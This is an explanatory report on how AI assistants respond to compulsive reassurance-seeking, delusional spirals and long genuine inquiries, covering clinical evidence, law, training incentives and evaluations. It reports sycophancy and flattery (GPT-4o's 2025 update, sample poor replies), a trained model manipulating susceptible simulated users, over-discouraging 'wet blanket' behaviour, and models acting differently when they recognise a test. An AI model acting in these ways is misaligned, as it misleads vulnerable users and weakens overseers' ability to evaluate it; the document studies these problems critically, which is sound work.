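| Suggest a pause | Distress may fade without an answer | They ignore it or feel dismissed |
| Decline to repeat the answer | They may learn that they can cope with doubt | They get angry or ask elsewhere |
| End the conversation | The exchange stops | They open a new chat, or lose contact when in danger |
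| Point to care | Someone can examine them and follow up | It feels like a brush-off |

Pointing the person to care usually comes last because it involves other people. But if someone mentions suicide, or the accountant's foot starts to drag, the assistant should do it right away.

Nobody has tested this sequence on assistants. Most of the evidence concerns what therapists, partners and parents say to anxious people.

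### Answering, then asking about the question

In a good first answer, the assistant can include what would change its view, for example "New weakness would change my view, but another twitch wouldn't." The accountant can then apply the answer to the next twitch without asking again. To avoid starting a new round of checking, the assistant can name something people notice without looking for it, such as tripping over one foot, and add that there is no need to test for it.

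If a user repeats a question, the assistant can ask what another answer would add. It can interpret the reply using a "stopping rule" that Zaboski and colleagues propose for therapists. Someone who uses an AI as a tool stops when the task is finished, while someone who uses it for reassurance stops when they reach a certain state of mind. An answer can satisfy "I need to know whether to book an appointment" but not "I need to feel sure." Zaboski and colleagues consider this an important sign, but nobody has yet shown that it reliably separates the two kinds of use.

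In Sheppard Pratt's *ChatOCD*, a therapist suggests that people with OCD ask themselves three questions before typing: Does this feel urgent? Am I trying to get rid of an uncomfortable feeling? Is the feeling closer to distress than to curiosity? Answering mostly yes suggests a compulsion. An assistant could ask the user one of these questions, but it shouldn't rely on the reply alone, because someone with chest pain would also answer yes to all three.

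Watkins's experiments support moving from "why" questions to "how" questions with someone like the librarian, who asks why everyone leaves them. His trial didn't show that this shift improves mood, however. With the accountant, the assistant has to choose its "how" questions carefully. "How will you get through the next hour?" is useful, but "How could you check your leg?" would encourage more checking.

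### Support instead of reassurance

Flatly refusing to reassure someone can backfire. Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety for *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (2017). When other people withheld reassurance, the interviewees typically became more frightened, and some of those with OCD felt angry or abandoned. Most kept asking or looked for someone else to ask. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare withholding reassurance to turning off the water when someone washes compulsively.

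They suggest helping people seek support instead of reassurance. Reassurance is meant to make a person more certain that they are safe, and support is meant to help them cope with distress. For example, "You don't have ALS" is reassurance, while "This is a frightening night, and you can get through it without knowing" is support. The second reply doesn't give the accountant a new claim about the disease to doubt.

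The accountant may find this switch harder than someone with OCD would. Seven of the ten people with health anxiety couldn't think of a time they had sought support for it, and five of those seven couldn't tell support from reassurance. But only half of the health-anxious group usually felt better after reassurance, compared with everyone in the OCD group, so people with health anxiety may lose less by giving it up. With ten people in each group, these proportions are rough.

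*How Do I Say This?* (Neal and Radomsky, 2019) compared the two approaches in an experiment. Participants did a kitchen task designed to make them feel threatened while a partner watched, then sought reassurance from the partner about whether things were safe. In one group of 51, partners declined to reassure them in the way therapists usually recommend, and in another group of 51, partners offered support. Participants found support much more helpful (by 1.22 standard deviations). Those offered it also asked for reassurance a little less often (by 0.33 standard deviations), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

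In *What do you really need?* (2019), 179 participants and partners read descriptions of both approaches, rated support as more acceptable and chose it more often. People are more likely to stay with an approach they accept, but this preference doesn't show that support reduces compulsions. University College London has planned a study of that question, in which 12 patients with OCD will alternate weekly between resisting the compulsion with emotional support and resisting it without (Health Research Authority, *A comparison of treatments for reassurance-seeking*).

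Support may work better with some reasoning added. *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability* describes an online experiment in which people read different kinds of feedback on a negative thought. Empathetic feedback was easier to accept, but questions that tested the evidence for the thought did more to weaken belief in it. Feedback that combined the two weakened belief most. Researchers selected the AI-drafted messages in advance, so the experiment shows what well-worded feedback can do once, but not how an assistant would respond to repeated requests.

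### What trials with families found

The closest human parallel to an assistant that keeps answering is a relative who accommodates a compulsion. *A randomized controlled trial of a brief family intervention to reduce accommodation* (Thompson-Hollands, 2015) cites a survey of 110 relatives of adults entering residential treatment for OCD, in which 97% accommodated the symptoms and 59% did so at least daily.

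Thompson-Hollands tested whether relatives could learn to accommodate OCD less. Eighteen adults with OCD all received exposure and response prevention. Some relatives, chosen at random, also attended two sessions in which they identified their accommodating habits and learned other ways to respond. Their accommodation fell a lot, and the patients' symptoms improved more than those of patients whose relatives had no training. But the trial was tiny, and it didn't test the training without treatment for the patient.

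A larger trial tested treating parents alone. Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, randomly assigned 124 anxious children aged 7 to 14 either to cognitive behavioural therapy or to SPACE, in which only the parents saw a therapist. SPACE was "noninferior", meaning that it was not worse than therapy for the child by more than a margin the researchers had set. Accommodation fell in both groups, but more with SPACE. According to Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior*, 87.5% of children improved significantly with SPACE and 75.5% with therapy, a gap that could be due to chance in groups this size. The trial had no untreated group, so we can't tell how many children would have improved anyway.

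Family accommodation at the start of treatment doesn't seem to prevent recovery if families get help to change it. *How family accommodation impacts anxiety and OCD treatment across the lifespan* (Dolan, 2026) reports on 67 young people and 131 adults in intensive programmes that trained relatives to accommodate less. Patients whose families had accommodated more at the start improved at least as much by the end as the other patients.

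No one has tested whether any of this transfers to assistants. SPACE parents cut back gradually rather than suddenly refusing to answer. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* explains that they first learn to acknowledge the child's anxiety and express confidence that the child can cope. They then pick one habit to change, tell the child the plan in a letter, and move on to another once they have reduced the first. An assistant could copy some of this by agreeing on a plan in advance and limiting it to one worry. But the accountant, unlike a child in SPACE, can open a new chat in seconds and ask an assistant that hasn't seen the question before.

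### Naming the pattern without shaming the person

An assistant can name a pattern by describing what has happened in the conversation, for example "This is the eleventh time we've come back to ALS tonight, and the symptoms are the same." But many people already know they are repeating themselves. One of Halldorsson and Salkovskis's interviewees with OCD described knowing that they were seeking reassurance and feeling embarrassed as they did it. For that person, hearing only the count would add shame without suggesting anything else to do, so the assistant should follow it with support or a practical step.

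A pause gives distress a chance to fade on its own. Zaboski and colleagues suggest that patients practise waiting gradually longer before they consult an AI. An assistant could suggest leaving the question until after breakfast, and offer to help then with a note for the doctor. The pause has failed if the accountant spends the night counting the minutes until breakfast. None of Zaboski and colleagues' treatment strategies has been tested in a trial yet.

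### Break reminders and the law

Companies can also build pauses into the product. OpenAI added break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, but there seems to be no published trial showing whether such reminders help people in a loop. In a study of online gambling, similar messages had little effect. Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on a virtual slot machine. Fewer than 1% of players stopped after a plain message. About twice as many, 1.4%, stopped after one that also compared their play with other people's and corrected common mistaken beliefs.

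The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, requires operators to give users they know are minors a reminder at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. The reminder must tell them to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It exempts those that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it could cover a general-purpose assistant. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI laws target companion AI and mental health* points out that the law doesn't specify how operators should find out a user's age.

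Other duties in SB 243 protect adults too. An operator must publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, it must also report each year how many of these referrals it made. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state's governor signed further bills in September 2026, including limits on children's chatbot sessions.

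New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and applies to users of any age. Operators must tell users that they aren't talking to a human at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours if it continues. They must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services. The law doesn't require the reminders to suggest a break.

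Neither three-hour rule would help much in conversation A. The accountant is an adult who already knows the assistant is a machine, and could easily ask eleven questions in under three hours. The bus driver in conversation B spread 160 turns over nine days and might never have seen a reminder. A timer also can't distinguish either of them from the nurse in conversation C.

### Declining, ending the chat and pointing to care

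Declining to repeat an answer is easiest to justify when the person has asked the assistant to do so. Sheppard Pratt's therapist passes on a standing instruction, suggested by ChatGPT, that tells an assistant not to give reassurance, certainty or probability estimates. Taken literally, this would also stop the assistant from giving the odds the first time someone asked about a new illness. An instruction limited to one fear, like the accountant's about ALS, avoids this problem.

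Zaboski and colleagues warn that assistants follow such instructions imperfectly, and that a distressed person can open a session without them. Checking that the instruction still works could even become a new compulsion. The researchers therefore treat the settings as an addition to gradual practice. At first, patients are allowed to ask one question, without follow-ups or rewording. Later they make small decisions before consulting the AI, and then without consulting it. Patients might still take the question to a search engine, a forum or a relative, so the plan has to cover those too.

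Ending the conversation is rarely a good response to a loop. In August 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end chats in extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, and told them not to do so when someone might be at imminent risk of harm. Neither the accountant nor the driver is abusing anyone. Ending the chat would leave the accountant as frightened as before, and the driver could take the theory to another assistant that has never questioned it.

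Suggesting that someone seek help works best when the suggestion has a specific purpose. The accountant could have one ordinary appointment to examine the leg and, if the questions continue, see a therapist who offers exposure and response prevention. The driver might first talk to a friend who has known them for years, and see a doctor soon if they have stopped sleeping. An assistant can only recommend these people. Moore told Stanford HAI that chatbots have no way to route an unstable person to help, and his team wants clear rules for handling a crisis.

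### Testing a claimed discovery

In 2026, AI systems proved major open problems in mathematics, so an assistant can't truthfully tell the driver that nobody makes a discovery by talking to a chatbot. But those successes don't make the driver's friction theory likely. The proofs were convincing because other people could check them. A theory about the physical world needs a comparable check, which means the driver's theory has to make a prediction that others can test.

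A test is valuable because its result can raise or lower confidence in a theory. Suppose the driver thinks the theory has a 10% chance of being right, and a certain prediction has a 95% chance of coming true if the theory is right but only a 5% chance if it is wrong. A successful prediction should raise the driver's confidence to about 68% and a failed one should lower it to about 0.6%, while praise should leave it unchanged.

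Suppose the theory says that space slows a moving clock in proportion to the square of the clock's speed. The driver doesn't know how strong this friction is, so they choose the strength that fits one measurement: a GPS satellite's clock loses about 7 microseconds a day because of its speed (weaker gravity more than makes up for this). They can then test the theory against a different measurement. In the 1970s, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, sent unstable particles called muons round a ring at 99.94% of the speed of light. The friction theory predicts that these muons should last twice as long as muons at rest. They actually lasted about 29 times as long, which is what Einstein's theory predicts.

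The friction theory is wrong in that form. The driver could change the formula to get 29, but the new version would need a further prediction, because anyone can adjust a theory to fit a number they already know. It helps if the driver writes down beforehand what result would make them give up the theory. Otherwise an agreeable assistant can repair the theory after every failed prediction, and the loop continues.

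Some claims need only a simple test. Allan Brooks believed his mathematics could break encryption, so someone could have encrypted a sentence and asked him to read it. Other claims need an outside reader who knows the subject. That reader should get the prediction and a page of working, without the long conversation in which the user and the assistant encouraged each other. A new conversation with another assistant can help as a first check, as it did for Brooks, if the user leaves out the earlier praise and asks for the most serious mistake.

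To check a mathematical claim, the user can try a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated rules and assumptions. The user's and the assistant's confidence don't affect the result. But a checker verifies only the statement it was given. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the assistant writes a faulty definition that counts every odd number as prime. Lean will accept an easy proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers, and the user may think they have proved the conjecture.

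An expert therefore has to read the definitions, the final statement and any added assumptions, which is usually much quicker than reading the whole proof. If the assumptions contradict each other, any statement can be proved from them. For a theory like the driver's, a checked proof shows only that the equations follow from the assumptions, and measurements are still needed to find out whether space has any friction.

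### Replies for the three conversations

At two in the morning, the accountant asks for the twelfth time whether the assistant is sure. A poor reply would be:

> You definitely don't have ALS, so please try not to worry! Twitches like yours are almost always caused by stress or caffeine. Would you like to go through your symptoms one by one so that we can rule it out completely?

The false certainty and the closing offer would both keep the loop going. A better reply would be:

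> Twitching without weakness is usually harmless, and nothing you've told me since I first said so changes that. We've come back to this eleven times tonight, and I don't think a new wording will settle it. If you've noticed weakness, such as tripping over one foot, I'd want to know now, but you don't need to test for it. Otherwise, you could book an ordinary appointment in the morning and let the doctor check. It's hard to lie there not knowing, but you can get through tonight without being certain. I can help you write two lines for the doctor, or we can talk about something else.

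This reply still answers the question, because the accountant hasn't asked the assistant to withhold the answer. It also offers a finite task, the note for the doctor. If the accountant rephrases the question, the assistant can answer in one sentence and still offer support.

On the ninth day, the driver asks for help with a letter to physics departments. A poor reply would be:

> Absolutely! Every great theory met resistance at first, and yours could change how we understand the universe. Here is a cover letter that presents your unified equations with the confidence they deserve.

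Calling the theory a delusion would be poor too, not least because the assistant helped to write it. A better reply would be:

> Before you send anything, I have to correct myself. I had no grounds for comparing you with Einstein. I also wrote most of these equations, and we haven't tested any of them. Let's do that now. You could choose the strength of the friction to fit the clocks on GPS satellites, then use the same value to work out how long a muon should last at 99.94% of the speed of light. I'd suggest writing down your answer, and what you'll conclude if it's wrong, before you look up the measurement. I'd hold the letters until then, and I wouldn't spend money or give up any work for this. Is there someone you trust who could look at it with you? And how have you been sleeping?

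The correction comes first because the driver has been relying on the praise. With the test, the assistant treats the driver as someone who can do physics, which it never did with its compliments. The driver may be hurt or look for an assistant that still praises the theory. No study has shown how often a reply like this works after nine days of agreement.

In the fifth month, the nurse asks why a brain tumour should excuse a patient if a bad upbringing doesn't excuse anyone else. The assistant should carry on:

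> One answer is that the tumour damaged the patient's ability to weigh reasons, while an upbringing usually helps to build that ability. But some upbringings damage it too. If you excuse people who were raised that way, you need to say how much damage is enough to excuse someone. Otherwise, you need another difference between them and the patient.

This gives the nurse a new distinction and an objection to it. Asking what the nurse hopes to gain, or pointing out that they have discussed blame for five months, would interrupt an argument that is still changing. Until the arguments stop changing or the nurse begins asking for comfort, the assistant can help most by raising a good objection, and it doesn't need to mention the length of the conversation.

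## How the behaviour could be trained and tested

Developers would have to train an assistant to treat similar-looking conversations differently if it is to give the better replies to the accountant and the driver and still give the reply to the nurse. Ordinary training on people's approval makes this harder.

### Why rewarding single replies teaches the wrong habit

Suppose raters see the accountant's twelfth question with two possible replies, and 75% of them prefer firm reassurance to emotional support. A preference model gives each reply a score r, and a common formula links the scores to the raters' choices:

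P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

A 75% preference means the scores differ by about 1.1. Developers then tune the assistant towards high-scoring replies, while a penalty of strength β keeps it near its earlier behaviour. In the standard method, the best possible result is

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

Three raters in four preferred reassurance, which is odds of 3 to 1. If the assistant used to give both replies equally often and β is 0.25, the odds of it giving reassurance are now 3⁴, or 81 to 1, which is about 99% of the time.

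The next example covers the whole night and uses invented figures. The accountant rates each reply out of 5, then asks again with probability p, so the average number of replies is 1/(1 − p). The accountant loses 20 minutes of sleep each round.

| | Reassure every time | Answer once, then offer support |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of each reply | 4.5 | 3 |
| Chance of asking again | 90% | 60% |
| Average number of replies | 10 | 2.5 |
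| Ratings added together | 45 | 7.5 |
| Sleep lost | 200 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Rating of the whole night, next morning | 2 | 4 |

Training on single replies favours reassurance, since every reply in the first column gets a good rating. Training on the sum of the ratings is worse, because the assistant gets a higher total each time the accountant has to ask again. Only the last two rows favour support, and nobody knows those figures when the accountant rates a reply. The 60% is the most doubtful number in the table. In Neal and Radomsky's experiment, support reduced requests for reassurance only slightly, if at all.

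### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

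OpenAI's usual tests before launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the encouraging numbers, and it decided to launch.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

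The user trial was badly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

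OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't report an experiment that removed the thumbs signal and left the other changes in place, so it's uncertain how much the signal contributed. The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users' ratings look good.

### What earlier experiments had found

Researchers had described the underlying problem well before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested five assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. It also analysed a large set of human comparisons between replies and found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Given a choice between a well-written sycophantic reply and a helpful correction of a misconception, a preference model usually chose the correction,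 but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply almost half the time.

Some sycophancy was present before training on human feedback began, and training against the preference model increased some forms of it but not others. Removing thumbs-up ratings therefore wouldn't make an assistant impartial.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to give such replies to those users. In one conversation it encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

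Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would have seen little wrong. Filtering out bad conversations with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in a commercial product. It suggests that an assistant trained on users' approval could treat the accountant differently from the nurse for the wrong reason, because it had learned to reassure whoever rewards it.

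### Waiting until the outcome is known

Developers could instead ask people to judge a reply after they have seen what came of it:

1. Someone talks to the assistant and then acts on the conversation, or decides not to.
2. The developer waits until the person has seen some of the consequences.
3. The person rates the earlier help in the light of those consequences.
4. The developer trains the assistant towards replies that earn good ratings at this later point.

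Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested a quicker version in *RLHS* (2025). Their assistant advised shoppers looking for products with particular features. When trained on ordinary feedback, it learned to please shoppers in ways that left them with worse purchases. The researchers then used a language model to simulate what would happen after each purchase, and collected ratings that took the simulated outcome into account. Assistants trained on these ratings served shoppers' actual goals better, including in a study with real people.

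A purchase is an easy case because the buyer soon finds out whether the product has the feature. The accountant could say the next morning how the night went, but a week might pass before anyone could tell whether the questions had become less frequent. The developer would then have to work out which of perhaps forty replies made the difference. People who stopped using the assistant because it harmed them would be among the least likely to send a rating.

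Waiting also doesn't help much with the driver, who will rate the assistant well for as long as they believe the theory. Developers would need an outcome that doesn't depend on the driver's opinion, such as whether the theory's prediction matched a measurement.

### Scoring a whole conversation

Another approach is to judge a reply by where the conversation is likely to go next. Shirley Wu, Michel Galley and colleagues did this in *CollabLLM* (2025) for tasks such as writing documents and programs. A simulated user continued the conversation several times from each candidate reply. The researchers scored each continuation on the finished work and on how well the assistant had interacted with the user, and deducted points for length. The reply's reward was the average of those scores, so a clarifying question could be rewarded for leading to a better document.

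In a study with 201 people, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%, compared with the alternatives. This is good evidence that rewards can be based on more than the next message. But Wu and colleagues could judge a finished document or program, and the nurse's conversation doesn't produce one. Scoring the assistant by the number of messages would train it to keep the accountant talking late into the night, but if a developer simply deducted points for length, the assistant would learn to cut the nurse short.

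A useful score would have to measure at least whether the person learned something and how they were afterwards. The nurse's new distinction would raise the score, the driver's next equation would add nothing, and the accountant's lost sleep would lower it. Developers would also need simulated users who react to a reply roughly as the accountant would, and these are hard to make.

### Written principles and paired dialogues

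Developers can also write down the principles they want followed and have a model apply them. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a two-stage version, *Constitutional AI*, in 2022. In the first stage, a model writes a reply, criticises it against a written principle and revises it, and the developers train it on the revisions. In the second, a model compares pairs of replies using the principles, and its choices replace human preferences about harm. Raters judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human feedback, and it was also less evasive.

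Anthropic still trains Claude towards a written constitution. A suitable principle for compulsive loops might be "Prefer the reply that this person would be glad of next week." Training on this principle wouldn't rely on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but the model would still have to guess what the person will think next week. If it compares replies for a single turn without the earlier messages, it can't detect that the same question has come up many times.

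Developers could use paired dialogues to teach a model to tell a compulsive loop from an inquiry. A developer would write one conversation of each kind on the same subject and end both with the same message. For example, the accountant and a physiology student might each write, "Are you sure about that?" after a long discussion of twitching. The developer would then supply the same two replies for both conversations, one that explains the evidence in more depth and one that briefly repeats the conclusion and offers support. The detailed reply is better for the student, and the brief one is better for the accountant.

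The better reply in one conversation is the worse reply in the other, so a preference model that ignores what happened earlier in the conversation can get only half of the comparisons right.

The closest published work is *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), by Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google. They trained models on examples in which a user's opinion was unrelated to whether a claim was true, and the models became less likely to agree with users who were wrong. Distinguishing a compulsive loop from a genuine inquiry is harder than separating opinion from truth, and there seem to be no published results from training models on paired examples of loops and inquiries.

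### What existing tests measure

Four tests from 2025 cover parts of the problem. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes one of them, Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, in which the model Kimi-K2 plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. Safety scores at launch ranged from about 22 out of 100 for a version of DeepSeek's R1 to about 87 for GPT-5.

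Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios for psychosis-bench, in which a user's delusion grows over 12 turns. They tested eight models, and in 51 of the 128 conversations the model never offered a safety intervention. SYCON-Bench, by Jiseung Hong and colleagues, measures how soon and how often a model abandons its position when a user keeps pressing. Larger models and those trained to reason resisted this pressure better, while tuning models to be good assistants tended to make them give way more. Hugging Face's INTIMA consists of 368 messages from people treating an assistant as a companion. All four models in its first test encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies.

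In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on real transcripts instead of invented ones. They gave the models 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported harm and had each model write the next reply. Every model showed less delusional and sycophantic behaviour than the original chatbots, but all still showed some. Larger, newer or more deliberate models weren't consistently better.

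The companies' own tests are the most recent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 has since succeeded, reports on simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Another Claude model plays the user, following a persona and tactics that Anthropic's experts specified. A conversation passes only if the assistant responds appropriately throughout.

| Model | Without product instructions | In the claude.ai app |
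|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 100% |

The margins of error are too wide to rank these models. Anthropic's standing instructions in the app made a much larger difference than the choice of model, so a developer can change this behaviour considerably without retraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports mental health results similar to those of Opus 5.

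Anthropic also runs a broad audit, in which one model probes another in about 4,100 sessions and a judge scores several dozen traits. The traits include sycophancy, encouraging delusions, and being a "wet blanket" (excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising). Anthropic found the model behind Fable 5.1 less sycophantic overall than its earlier models, but more of a wet blanket than its immediate predecessor. Publishing only the first result would have left out a change for the worse that matters to the nurse.

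OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol in all six of its tests for users under 18, one of which covers emotional reliance. OpenAI draws these tests from difficult real conversations, so their failure rates don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats.

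| Test | What it simulates | What it scores | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral-Bench | A trusting seeker over 20 turns | Resisting or reinforcing delusions | Inquiries that should continue |
| psychosis-bench | A scripted delusion over 12 turns | Confirming delusions, enabling harm, offering help | How a user would react to a good reply |
| SYCON-Bench | A user who keeps pressing a view | How soon and how often the model gives way | Whether it changes its mind for good reasons |
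| INTIMA | A single emotional message | Encouraging companionship or setting boundaries | Anything that develops over time |
| DelusionEval | Real harmful chats, up to 20 messages at a time | Delusional, sycophantic and harmful replies | Where the conversation would go next |
| Anthropic's multi-turn tests | Users at risk, played by Claude | Appropriate replies throughout | Everyday worry that never becomes a crisis |
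| OpenAI's production benchmarks | Difficult cases from real use | Keeping to the company's safety policies | Permitted replies that still feed a loop |

None of these tests pairs loops with inquiries of the same length. Anthropic comes closest to testing for both errors. According to its *Protecting well-being of users*, the company's longer tests check whether Claude offers resources without being overbearing and avoids both refusing too much and sharing too much.

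### Why a good score can mislead

The most obvious weakness of these tests is that they use simulated users, who don't lose sleep or get relief from reassurance only for it to wear off ten minutes later. Results can also depend on the kind of user the developer chooses to simulate. *AI Induced Psychosis*, a 2025 investigation, found that Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of simulated users, and concluded that the model was susceptible to the particular kind of seeker in Spiral-Bench.

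Replaying real transcripts avoids invented users, but it can make a new model look like an improvement when it isn't. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on conversations that had mostly come from GPT-4o, its replies were much better than those in the transcripts. They had selected conversations that went badly, and a model's replies vary between attempts, so some improvement was likely. If someone collects a hundred dice that have just landed on six and rolls them again, only about 17 will show a six, though the dice haven't changed. Missing memory and product instructions may also explain some of the gap. Testers should therefore compare a new model with a fresh run of the old one, rather than with the original transcripts.

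The researchers also had to restart from the original transcript at every turn. If a model questioned the driver's theory in one reply, the transcript for the next turn still contained the old chatbot's praise instead, so the test can't show whether early questioning would have changed the conversation. GPT-5.4 produced more delusional replies and discouraged violence less often when it was given more of the earlier conversation.

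Judges make mistakes that can hide real progress. The lay raters whom Chi and colleagues recruited caught only 60% of endorsing replies, and they also wrongly flagged 14% of the others. If the true share of endorsing replies is t, such raters will report

0.60t + 0.14(1 − t).

If a developer halves the true share from 40% to 20%, the raters will report a fall from 32% to only 23%. In Chi and colleagues' study, two model judges agreed substantially with clinically trained raters, and neither had written the replies it judged. This is better than the Leiden benchmark, where GPT-5.4 graded some of its own replies. Chi and colleagues also had the judges decide whether a behaviour was present before rating how strong it was, which makes it easier to see where judges disagree. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* treats variation between judges,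 the choice of measures and the weight given to each measure as sources of uncertainty in its scores.

Most of these tests also cover only one conversation, so an assistant could pass every night and still take part in the same loop for a month. OpenAI has begun testing Astra with a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations, but the safeguard is for self-harm and violence. Results from a developer interface also may not hold in the app, as Kirgis and colleagues found.

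A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A model that has learned to recognise a simulated seeker could be sceptical with the seeker and still flatter the driver.

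Measuring real use is a partial remedy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* distinguishes its offline tests, which are close to a worst case and often begin with bad replies from older models, from online measurements of how common a risk is among users. The online measurements catch changes that a fixed test can't, but they still depend on a judge reading the transcript, so they can't show effects outside the conversation, such as how someone slept.

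### A proposed evaluation

This is a proposal that nobody has run. The first part would use 200 pairs of conversations, each with one loop and one deep inquiry. The two conversations in a pair would have the same subject, length and time of day, and about the same amount of emotion. They would also end with the same message, so that only the earlier turns could show which was which.

| Subject | Loop | Inquiry of equal length |
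|---|---|---|
| Muscle twitches | The accountant asks about the same risk in new words | A student asks how nerves, muscles and electrical tests work |
| A theory of gravity | The driver adds a claim at every turn | An amateur derives predictions and drops the ones that fail |
| Free will | The nurse repeats old arguments late at night to quiet a dread | The nurse answers objections and revises the view |

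Where possible, the conversations should come from real people who have agreed to their use and can say how things turned out. Clinicians and subject experts would label each conversation without seeing the other half of its pair. Cases they disagree on would go into a separate set, because forcing a label on them would make the test look more precise than it is. Some loops should include new evidence late on, such as the accountant's dragging foot, which the assistant has to answer properly. The pairs should stay private so that developers can't train on them.

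Other judges, who don't know which assistant wrote a reply, would record two kinds of error. A missed loop is a reply that feeds the loop, for example with another reassurance or an untested equation. A false interruption is a reply that responds to an inquiry by turning from the subject to the person's use of the assistant, suggesting they stop, or declining to continue. An assistant passes a pair only if it avoids both errors. Judges should also note how strong each interruption was, since asking the nurse what has changed is a smaller mistake than recommending a therapist.

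With 200 pairs, an error rate of 10% would have a margin of about plus or minus 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large improvement but not a small one. Simulated users could then continue each conversation for ten more turns, to test whether an assistant that responded well once goes back to reassurance when the user insists.

### Why always suggesting a break would fail

Suppose an assistant interrupts at random with probability q, regardless of the conversation. It misses a share 1 − q of the loops and wrongly interrupts a share q of the inquiries. These error rates add up to 100%, so it can reduce one only by increasing the other. Its chance of passing a pair, by interrupting the loop but not the inquiry, is q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

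| Assistant | Missed loops | False interruptions | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always suggests a break | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Never interrupts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Interrupts at random, half the time | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Interrupts if the chat is longer than average | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Uses the history, with some mistakes | 20% | 10% | 72% |

The first row is generous because it assumes that suggesting a break replaces the reassurance. If the assistant reassures the accountant a twelfth time and then adds "perhaps take a break", it has still reinforced the compulsion. The timer in the fourth row passes no pairs because both conversations in a pair are the same length, so it interrupts both or neither. The 72% in the last row is 0.8 × 0.9, which assumes that the two errors are independent.

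Testing on equal numbers of loops and inquiries makes the errors easy to measure, but it doesn't reflect real use. If 1 conversation in 200 is a loop, as in the earlier example, always suggesting a break would do less harm than never suggesting one only if a missed loop were more than 199 times as harmful as a false interruption. That might be true for the worst spirals, but it seems unlikely for an ordinary evening's worry.

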